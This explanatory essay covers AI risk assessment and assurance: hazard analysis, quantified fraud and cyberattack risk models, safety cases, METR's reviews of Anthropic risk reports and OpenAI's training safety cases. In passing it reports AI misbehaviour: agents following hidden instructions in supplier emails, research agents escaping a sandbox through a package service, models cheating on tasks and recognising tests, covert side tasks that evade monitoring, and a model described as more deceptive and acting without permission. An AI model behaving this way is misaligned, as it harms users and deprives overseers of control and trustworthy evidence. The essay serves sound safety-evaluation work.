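The researchers also looked for ways controls could weaken even when everyone did their job properly. Staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, turn off alerts that have never caught anything and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all reduce the margin of safety. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation alongside its code, which makes them more likely to check whether the code does what the agent claims than to judge it independently.

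A review of the companies' published safety frameworks found a named authority for expanding a model's deployment but none for cutting it back. The companies may have assigned that job internally without saying so.

Carlucci and colleagues had language models suggest many of the causes of these hazards, and they describe the result as a set of candidates. They did not rank the hazards or confirm that any of them occurs in practice. They also accept that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

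The best evidence that STPA finds real problems comes from outside AI. Mylius describes a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Earlier knowledge of the defects they found would "likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", although this judgement was made with hindsight.

### Putting numbers on a chain of events

Analysts build quantified risk models to decide which hazard deserves attention first, which STPA does not show. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows.

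Suppose the machine-parts distributor lets an AI agent read suppliers' emails and prepare payments. A fraudster sends an email with hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details. The fraud succeeds only if the agent follows the instructions, the monitoring software misses the change, and the clerk approves the payment. The company has no record of such frauds, so it tests the agent and the software to estimate how often each fails, and asks experts for the other estimates. The figures in this example are invented.

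| Factor | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails a year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Agent follows the instructions | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Monitor misses the change | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Clerk approves the payment | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Loss per payment | £50,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| **Expected loss a year** | **£156** | **£5,000** | **£160,000** |

The best estimates imply one successful fraud every 20 years. The low and high totals are much further apart than any of the ranges used to calculate them, because they are based on all five estimates being wrong in the same direction by the full amount.

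That is unlikely if the errors are unrelated. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the five values and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Each range extends by a factor of two either way, so the 90% range for the expected loss extends by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, either way, from roughly £1,100 to £24,000 a year.

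Dependence between the steps can greatly change this result. The clerk approves 25% of fraudulent payments overall, but may trust the monitor and approve 80% of those it has not flagged. Only the payments that the monitor misses matter here, so the calculation should use 80% instead of 25%, which raises the expected loss from £5,000 to £16,000.

The estimates can also all be wrong in the same direction. If fraudsters get better AI tools, they may send more emails, fool the agent and the monitor more often, and steal more each time. In the extreme case where all five errors move together, the 90% range is the full range in the table, £156 to £160,000.

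Five factors form ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume the factors are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified".

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has used this approach to estimate how much AI helps criminals and governments carry out cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

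For each kind of attack, the researchers first estimated the yearly damage without useful AI. They then asked how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had a model able to solve tasks of a given difficulty in two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. To allow for dependence between steps, they asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded. Their simulation also took all its values from one expert at a time, so that a pessimist's estimates were not mixed with those of other experts.

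Researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They studied ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Each expert gave 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discussed them with the others and then revised them. For the other eight attacks, the researchers prompted a language model to answer as five different experts, and had one human expert check for implausible answers.

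In the models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Most of that result depends on estimates from experts simulated by a language model. When human and simulated experts estimated the same attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

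In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that current tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than those for attacks without AI, which lowered the average. Part of the apparent reduction therefore came from the width of the model's uncertainty ranges.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, the numbers make it easier to see where experts disagree. If one expert expects AI to double the number of attackers and another expects a tenfold increase, later crime figures may show whose estimate was closer.

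Cybercrime is also an unusually favourable subject, because companies and governments have recorded attacks for decades. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that evaluators of biological risks have no comparable database, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Relying on expert judgement has some precedent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US nuclear regulator uses expert estimates in assessing power plants. But nuclear engineers know much more about how a reactor works than anyone knows about a language model. For loss of control, Carlucci and colleagues found no agreed set of steps to estimate and no past catastrophe to start from.

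Wisakanto and colleagues deal with the lack of data by using broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, for both likelihood and severity. The assessor estimates the chance that a dangerous capability exists (say, 1% to 10%), the chance that someone misuses it (10% to 100%), and the chance that the misuse causes harm (0.1% to 1%). Multiplying these gives a result between one in a million and one in a thousand. A single number would hide how little the assessor knows, though a range this wide may not be enough to decide whether to release a model.

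### Capability thresholds and forecasts

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds for warning of hazards. These are levels of ability at which the companies promise to add safeguards, tighten security or pause deployment. A model usually gains an ability before anyone uses that ability to do harm, so reaching a threshold can give early warning.

Crossing a threshold shows that a model could contribute to harm, but doesn't measure how likely or severe that harm is. Some thresholds are also vague. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which two assessors could interpret very differently. California's frontier AI law is more concrete about harm. It defines catastrophic risk by a possible contribution to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A company would still need a risk model to connect a test score to either figure.

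Tests can also fail to detect that a model has crossed a threshold, so Wisakanto and colleagues treat test results as lower bounds on what a model can do.

Forecasts can give a company more time to prepare, but models may improve faster than forecast. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in February 2025. Extending a straight line through those scores gives about 27% for October 2025, but the best model at that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 55%. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different tests of different models, but a company that had planned its safeguards around the straight line would have had them ready too late.

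Experts also disagree more about more capable systems. When the nine experts in Murray and colleagues' study estimated quantities such as the number of attackers, their answers varied more when the imagined AI could solve harder tasks. Forecasts are therefore less certain for more capable future systems, which are the ones a company most needs to be warned about.

### Banks that passed their stress tests

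A financial regulator can look ahead with a stress test. The regulator describes a severe hypothetical crisis, such as a recession with falling house prices, and calculates whether a bank would have enough capital to absorb its losses. It can then order the bank to raise more capital before any crisis begins.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee American home loans, had to pass a regulator's stress test in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The government took control of both in September 2008. In *The failure of supervisory stress testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) call the test "a spectacular failure" and identify two problems with how the regulator modelled 30-year mortgages. The regulator never updated the model while the test was in force, and it assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

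The regulator correctly identified falling house prices as a hazard and tested for them. But it underestimated how bad the fall could be, and kept using old estimates of how borrowers would behave.

Europe's 2011 bank stress test failed in a different way. The European Banking Authority published results for 90 banks on 15 July. Its main measure was the core Tier 1 ratio, which is a bank's most reliable capital as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. According to FIRSTonline, the ratio at Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, would fall from 12.1% to 10.4% in the imagined crisis. The pass mark was 5%, and only eight banks did better than Dexia.

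Less than 12 weeks later, Dexia was close to collapse, and Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for its Belgian business. The European Banking Authority (2011) had recommended that banks that failed the test produce a plan for raising capital by 15 October. Dexia had passed easily but needed a rescue before that date.

The European bank stress tests did not include a scenario in which a government defaulted on its debts. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reports that Andrea Enria, who chaired the European Banking Authority, acknowledged that the tests had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how they treated government debt. Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports that the European Commission defended the tests, arguing that the market for government debt had deteriorated since July.

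The method exists to show what happens when conditions get worse, so the market's deterioration, though real, is a weak defence of it. Many people could see that a government might default during a European debt crisis, but the authority left this hazard out of its scenario. A bank with a large margin of safety in that scenario had too little for what actually happened.

### Hazards that nobody lists

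The main objection to all these methods is that analysts can list only the hazards they can imagine. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their cyberattack models, which do not cover entirely new kinds of attack. A risk model can make the problem worse if its precise total leads people to forget what it leaves out.

STPA reduces the problem somewhat, because going through every command in four ways forces analysts to consider combinations that a group discussion might skip. According to Mylius, the AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025 mentioned workshops and internal discussions but no systematic method. STPA still depends on the diagram, however. If the diagram doesn't show the package service as a way for agents to exchange messages, analysts won't ask what happens when they do.

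Analysts can prevent a harm without imagining its cause. For example, cutting the package service's internet connection would also have blocked undiscovered routes through the service. Constraining what an agent can reach therefore covers more than a list of known attacks. The constraint works only if the agent cannot bypass it, and it offers little help with harms that come through permitted channels, such as persuasive but false advice to an engineer.

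Analysts can also leave a margin for what they have missed, as Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, but they can't calculate how large it should be. Dexia passed the European bank stress test in July 2011 by more than five percentage points and still needed a government rescue that October.

Comparing lists of hazards from different analysts can give a rough estimate of how many they all missed. Suppose two teams study the coding agent separately. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it also found half of all hazards, there are about 60 in total. The teams found 50 between them, which leaves about 10 that neither found.

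This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate is more informative if the teams have different backgrounds, for example if one is made up of security specialists and the other of the engineers who use the agent every day.

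## What does a safety case add?

A company needs more than a list of hazards to decide whether it can switch a system on. Someone must also argue that the controls deal with those hazards well enough, and in a safety case the developer makes that argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting, and one that its author must be able to defend.

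The managers of the machine-parts distributor state that customers owe the business £14 million, but don't have to explain why anyone should believe that figure. The auditor decides what to test, and accounting rules settle what counts as an error. In a safety case, the developer has to state the claim, supply the evidence and explain why it supports the claim. A reviewer then looks for a step in the argument that fails. If the developer cannot make a convincing argument, the company should not use the system, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

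The auditor who passed the plant's gas detectors in 2007 only needed to see that it had some. Anyone writing a safety case would have had to claim that the detectors would warn workers in time, and the alarm settings would have been evidence against that claim.

A company can also have its safety case audited. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify AI developers' safety claims, and to choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's.

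### A small case for a coding agent

Suppose an AI company wants its engineers to use a coding agent on the software that runs its live systems. The figures in this example are invented. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on US Defense Department principles, offers a standard top claim that a system kept to its stated scope will do what it is meant to do "without introducing unacceptable risks" for as long as it is in use.

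The company has to replace those general words with specific ones. Its scope is 10,000 working sessions over three months, with one version of the agent and a fixed set of permissions. It will accept at most a 1% chance that a harmful change written by the agent reaches the live systems in that time.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a harmful change in at most 1 session in 10,000 | 30,000 replayed sessions without one | The agent behaves the same way in replays as in real work |
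| The monitoring software and the human reviewer together miss at most 1% of harmful changes | They caught all 300 harmful changes that security staff planted | The agent's own harmful changes would be no harder to spot |
| No change reaches the live systems without passing both checks | The access settings, and a failed attempt to get round them | Nobody alters the settings |

The first two limits come from the rule of three. The top claim follows by multiplication. The expected number of harmful changes is 10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.01, so the chance of one getting through is at most 1%. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

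A reviewer from outside the team then challenges the case with defeaters, specific reasons why a step might be wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it.

The reviewer has read in the staff handbook that engineers can skip the checks for urgent repairs. If the agent's changes could skip them too, the sub-claim about access would be false. The company replies that its software prevents this for anything the agent has written. The reviewer tries to submit 20 of the agent's changes as urgent repairs and the software rejects them all, so this defeater fails.

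The reviewer then asks who wrote the 300 planted changes. Security staff wrote them in an afternoon and didn't explain them. But the agent explains every change it proposes, and these explanations can sway reviewers, as Carlucci and colleagues warned. So the planted changes may have been much easier to catch than the agent's would be. To test this, the company tells the agent to write 100 harmful changes and make them look innocent. The monitor and the reviewers miss 20 of them.

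This defeater succeeds because, with a miss rate of 20%, the expected number of harmful changes rises to 0.2 and the chance of at least one is about 18%. An auditor who had checked only that the 300 tests took place and that staff had recorded the results correctly would have found nothing wrong.

Nobody has seen the agent do any harm in real work, but the company no longer has an argument for using it as planned. If reviewers still miss 20% of harmful changes, the company can run all 10,000 sessions only if it shows that the agent writes a harmful change at most once in 200,000 sessions, which would take 600,000 clean replays. Instead, it allows only 500 sessions on the live systems, which brings the chance back to 1%, and gives the agent other work that cannot affect those systems. Reviewers will also judge each change before they read the agent's explanation. The company will need new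 planted changes to test this procedure, because the reviewers have already seen the old ones.

### The Nimrod safety case

Companies usually write safety cases for systems they already want to use. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, working with the Ministry of Defence, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

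Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. The fire probably started when fuel reached a hot-air duct. The aircraft's design had allowed this for decades, and a competent safety case should have identified the flaw. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and understandable, and calling them risk cases.

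Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, made a more general criticism in 2011. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is safe and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysts do.

Supporters of safety cases have accepted much of this criticism. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) proposes actively searching for defeaters to counter confirmation bias. The search can include whole counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. This seems right, but it only works if the person searching wants to find defeaters, because an author can instead list ten weak objections and answer every one.

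Leveson also pointed out how little evidence there is that safety cases reduce accidents. UK law has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But the government moved offshore safety to a different regulator around the same time, so nobody can credit later improvements to safety cases alone.

Audits have the same problem. It is much easier to find out whether a safety case changed a decision. The coding agent's case, for example, led to a cut from 10,000 sessions to 500. If a company has written several safety cases and none has changed its plans, that is a reason to suspect they are only paperwork.

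### Confidence under Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends making safety cases more rigorous by making each step of the argument deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must also be true. This is why the coding agent's case needs its sub-claim about access. Without it, reviewers could catch 99% of the harmful changes they see while other harmful changes reached the live systems by a route nobody was watching.

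A deductive argument can still rest on false premises, so an assessor also has to judge the evidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that Assurance 2.0 does this partly with "confirmation measures" based on subjective probabilities. The basic idea is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

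Suppose an assessor is initially 50% sure that the coding agent's monitor and reviewers miss at most 1% of its harmful changes. She gives them a 90% chance of catching all 300 crude planted changes if the claim is true, and a 60% chance if it is false, because even mediocre reviewers catch crude changes. The perfect score then raises her confidence only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

If the agent had tried hard to hide all 300 changes, a perfect score would be less likely, say 30% if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. That score would raise her confidence to 0.3 ÷ 0.31, or about 97%. A score of 300 out of 300 is therefore far better evidence on the harder test than on the easier one.

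Some practitioners instead count the defeaters they have resolved. The coding agent's original case would score one out of two. The score doesn't measure how much confidence resolving each defeater adds, and an author could raise it to nine out of ten by adding and resolving eight trivial defeaters, without resolving the one that made the case fail.

Assurance 2.0 also requires someone to accept the doubts that remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts these into several kinds. Evidential doubt concerns the quality of the evidence. For example, the coding agent might have recognised the 30,000 replays as a test. Contextual doubt concerns the world outside the system. Attackers might, for instance, start to hide instructions in public software that the agent downloads. A company can deal with some contextual doubt by monitoring the system in use.

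Small doubts also add up. If an argument needs ten premises and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. The system may still be safe if a premise is false, but the argument no longer shows that it is.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby worry that developers draw system boundaries too narrowly and don't say clearly enough which risks are tolerable. At OpenAI, for instance, a safety case covering only the sandbox would have left out the package service through which the agents escaped. They also think AI assurance lacks the theories needed to predict a system's behaviour, which engineers have for an aircraft's flight controls. Critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday software does, and the methods used for everyday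 software can't simply be scaled up to provide it.

### Unable, prevented or unwilling

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sorts the possible explanations by whether a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, is prevented from causing one by safeguards, or could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to. The paper adds that people might one day rely on credible AI systems for advice about models too advanced for humans to judge.

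Inability is the easiest to test, and the argument is strong while a model fails even simple versions of a dangerous task. It gets weaker as models pass the tests, because a model that passes the hardest test available could be capable of much more. Anthropic had this problem with its model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Its main evidence that the model could not do the work of an entry-level researcher was a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace one within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes that five of them had at first thought this likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but could not tell how much.

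A developer can also accept that a model has dangerous abilities and argue that access limits, monitoring and human review would stop it from using them. But a model that gets better at ordinary work may also get better at finding gaps in these safeguards. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when instructed to. Anthropic later told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

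The argument that a model is trustworthy depends on how it behaves in tests, how the developer trained it and how its predecessors behaved. All of this is weaker evidence if the model can tell when someone is testing it. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly on this point. It expected models to recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests, and wanted Anthropic to study how that affected their behaviour. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

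A model's good behaviour may not carry over to its successor either. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests of alignment, which is how well a model keeps to what people want from it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, according to which GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and sometimes went ahead without asking permission.

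Developers combine these arguments so that the case can still hold if one fails. But a single improvement in a model's abilities could weaken all three, if it makes the model more dangerous, better at evading monitors and better at recognising tests. Safeguards can improve too, and a more capable model can help to monitor others. The developer has to show that the safeguards are improving fast enough to match the model's abilities.

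### What METR accepted and disputed

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to published safety cases for frontier models. In an early one, which METR assessed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now plans a risk report every three to six months. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review.

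The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment (models pursuing goals that nobody intended) in eight numbered claims. One is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Another is that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, which is the hardest kind of claim to support, because nobody can list the threats they have missed. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also says that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models now score too highly for the tests to measure their limits.

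METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but disputed the arguments for them. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It accepted three of Anthropic's four general claims and was uncertain about the fourth, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

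METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. The staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating any important field. After Anthropic proposed changes to the report, METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

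Both times, METR relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6. It is weaker evidence about sabotage that would take more than a few weeks to discover. But nobody had any of this evidence when Anthropic decided to release the model, and the main purpose of a safety case is to inform that decision.

The reviews improved the reports. Anthropic revised the sabotage report after reading METR's draft review, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

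METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Who saw the evidence

METR's access has varied a lot. For the Opus 4.6 review, it saw the full sabotage report, including five passages withheld from the public, and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It judged that publishing those passages would have told the public little more about the risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but asked only for a change to one minor point that revealed too much about the model's training.

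Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had less material, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a veto and did not use it.

By then, Anthropic had announced better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. METR could publish without prior approval, although Anthropic could still redact certain information, such as customer data.

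Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November 2026. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but the public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted this evidence, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

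Shareholders don't see the distributor's invoices either, but they know which accounting rules the auditor applied, and another auditor with the same invoices would probably reach a similar opinion. Two reviewers who studied Anthropic's private data could honestly disagree about what it means, and readers couldn't tell which of them was right.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Many safety cases concern the decision to put a system into use. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a safety case at that stage would have come too late. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational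 north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines deal with confirmation bias more directly than Anthropic's reports do. According to 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague must look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk separately, and present both in a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the case is valid.

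One sceptical leader is therefore enough to stop a run, which is a strength. But the dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI, which loses time and money whenever it pauses training. Bu reports that OpenAI counts responsibility for safety in its performance reviews, which may offset some of the pressure to keep training. Mowshowitz was not sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full.

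OpenAI has since put some of it into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements slow its releases. OpenAI also concludes from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain its most capable models. Under the September guidelines, if anyone finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause all training that depends on that safety case.

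## How long does a conclusion about an AI system stay valid?

If the machine-parts distributor replaces its payment software in January 2028, the auditor's opinion on its 2027 accounts will be as valid as before, because the change can't affect what happened in 2027. But a company can change an AI system the week after someone assesses it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks".

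Suppose the distributor uses an AI agent to read suppliers' emails, file their invoices and draft replies. A clerk reads each draft before sending it. In March an assessor concludes that the agent is safe enough for this work. Any of these changes could undermine that conclusion:

| What changes | Example | Finding that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI provider replaces it with a newer version | Every error rate the assessor measured |
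| System prompt, the standing instructions for every task | A manager adds "avoid unnecessary questions" | The agent asks a clerk about unclear invoices |
| Tools | The agent gets a web browser | Hidden instructions can reach it only by email |
| Permissions | The agent may edit supplier records as well as read them | Its mistakes can't alter bank details |
| Filters | IT staff loosen the spam filter after complaints | Few fraudulent emails reach the agent |
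| Users | Sales staff start using it for customer complaints | The test emails resemble the real ones |
| Scale | The agent handles 10,000 emails a day instead of 100 | The clerk has time to read every draft |

An AI agent makes more mistakes as it is used more, even if its error rate stays the same. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one email out of 10,000 will average about one every 100 days if it sends 100 emails a day, and about one a day if it sends 10,000.

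The distributor doesn't control all of these changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a customer's usual procedures for approving changes will not catch a provider's new model version, because nobody at the customer has changed anything. A conclusion can also become invalid while the system stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, lists incidents and newly discovered hazards among the reasons a safety claim can lapse.

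*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) makes a useful distinction between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to the present situation. Shajari's example is a trading agent tested under certain assumptions about the market. After a severe disruption, the test results are still accurate but no longer apply, so the agent should lose some authority, perhaps by needing human approval for each trade. An order already queued would also need fresh approval. Shajari has tried this only with a simulated broker.

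### Conditions that end a conclusion

A validity condition is a stated fact that must stay true for an assurance conclusion to hold. The assessor's March report might state that the conclusion holds for one named version of the model, with the listed instructions and permissions, for up to 200 emails a day, until 30 September. If any of these conditions fails, the conclusion lapses until someone reviews the change. Brundage and colleagues propose automatically downgrading an AI company's certificate after a material change. In aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must already apply to amend its certificate.

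A condition such as "staff use the agent sensibly" is useless because nobody could show that it had failed. In its safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, and extended this conclusion to "immediate successors" within four months. That limit is better, but still loose. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected that it had no measurable criteria. They also noted that during such a period developers try to improve models' planning and creative thinking, which customers want but which would also help a model to scheme. They wanted the safety case to explain what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

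It is harder to decide how large a change must be to count. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues found no consensus on what should trigger a new review of an AI system. *Recursive Governance* proposes suspending an agent after every new model version until it passes a fresh validation. If the provider updated its model every two weeks and validation took one week, the distributor could use its agent only half the time. Staff would also have a reason not to report changes.

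A looser rule can miss small changes that add up. If an agent's accuracy falls by half a percentage point in each of ten updates, the total loss is five points, although no single update looked important. The assessor should therefore compare each new version with the version originally assessed as well as the previous one.

### An agent gets access to payments

In March, the assessor sent the distributor's agent 1,000 test emails containing hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details. The agent followed them in 50 cases and drafted a reply accepting the new details. The assessor tolerated this 5% rate because a clerk read every draft and the agent couldn't pay anyone. The report therefore includes the validity condition that the agent has no means of moving money. (The figures are invented.)

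In June the finance manager, short of staff, connects the agent to the payment system so it can pay invoices of up to £10,000 by itself. The model is the same and may still follow 5% of hidden instructions, but the conclusion is no longer valid because it depended on the clerk checking payments. If 20 fraudulent emails arrive each year, the distributor can now expect to lose about one payment a year, and more once fraudsters discover that nobody is checking.

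The distributor can detect the change by comparing the agent's configuration with the one the assessor examined. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a machine-readable inventory of an agent's tools, approvals, memory and other features, so that software can flag risky differences between versions. In this example, the software would find a payment tool that wasn't there in March, mark the conclusion as lapsed and block the tool. The comparison should run before a change takes effect, because an agent could make many payments before a nightly check.

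The inventory of tools may be incomplete. If the finance manager had instead given the agent a password for the bank's website, the inventory might not show it. The distributor should also check its bank's records of who can make payments, much as an auditor writes to customers instead of relying on the sales ledger.

The assessor can reopen only the parts of the safety argument that the change has made invalid or uncertain, prioritizing them by cost and how critical each is to safety, as *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes. The tests of whether the agent files invoices correctly are probably still valid, though the assessor should repeat a few in case the new tool has affected the agent's other work.

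The assessor needs to repeat the hidden-instruction tests with the payment tool connected to a dummy bank account. The assessor also needs to do a new hazard analysis for payments and test the £10,000 limit, including whether the agent can get round it by splitting a large invoice into several payments. If the agent still follows 5% of the hidden instructions, the simplest remedy is to go back to having the clerk approve payments.

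Old records can sometimes replace new tests. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays logged episodes of an agent's work to evaluate a proposed change, such as a stricter safety gate. The log already contains the result for any episode in which the gate would have allowed everything the agent did. But if the gate would have blocked an action and let the agent try again, there is no record of what the agent would have tried next.

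In their experiment, a log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether to approve either of two such gates. The researchers then reran only the blocked episodes from saved states and reached the same decisions as live testing with half as many calls to the agent. A new payment tool would be harder to assess this way because the agent might have used it at many points in the old episodes.

### Three rhythms of review

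Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing the parts of a company that change faster more often. Auditors would conduct in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, safety culture and security, once or twice a year. Events such as a new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger their own reviews. Automated checks would run continuously on what changes fastest, including configuration, the live system's behaviour and how people use the system.

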